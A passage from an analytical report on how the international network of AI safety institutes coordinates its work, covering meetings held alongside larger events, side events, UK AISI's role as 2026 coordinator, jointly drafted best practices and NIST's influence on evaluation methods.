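After San Francisco, every meeting took place alongside a bigger event. This is a cheap substitute for a secretariat, because the bigger event has its own organisers and many of the experts would be there anyway. The members also have to meet on dates that other people set.

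It is unclear who organised the network's own sessions in Paris and Vancouver, but members did run part of the Vancouver programme. Japan AISI, with the Canadian institute's help, held a side event there on Japan's new AI law and on a G7 scheme under which companies report how they manage AI risks.

In 2026 UK AISI did much of what a secretariat would do. It published a post summarizing the San Diego talks, including the points the members had not agreed on, and said there that it would lead the drafting of more detailed best practices later that year. The members completed the first of these documents in July. The Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes each wrote a separate paper on a question left open in San Diego. Singapore's paper covered the testing of whole AI systems.

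This is close to the fixed secretariat in one country that The Future Society described, except that the staff belong to a national institute and the arrangement may be temporary. It has the advantages The Future Society predicted, since the institute already had experts and contacts. It also has the weakness it predicted, because one government now does most of the organising, whereas two shared it in 2024. No member has publicly complained of British bias.

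The United States still has some influence over the content, because American scientists can shape the network's methods through published guidance whether or not their government chairs it. According to UK AISI, the July document builds on existing guidance, "most notably" NIST's publication on evaluations.

No public announcement up to November 2026 mentions a secretariat or a shared budget. In its February post, the British institute described itself as "Network Coordinator in 2026", which suggests that the role has a fixed term, but the members have not said who will hold it in 2027.
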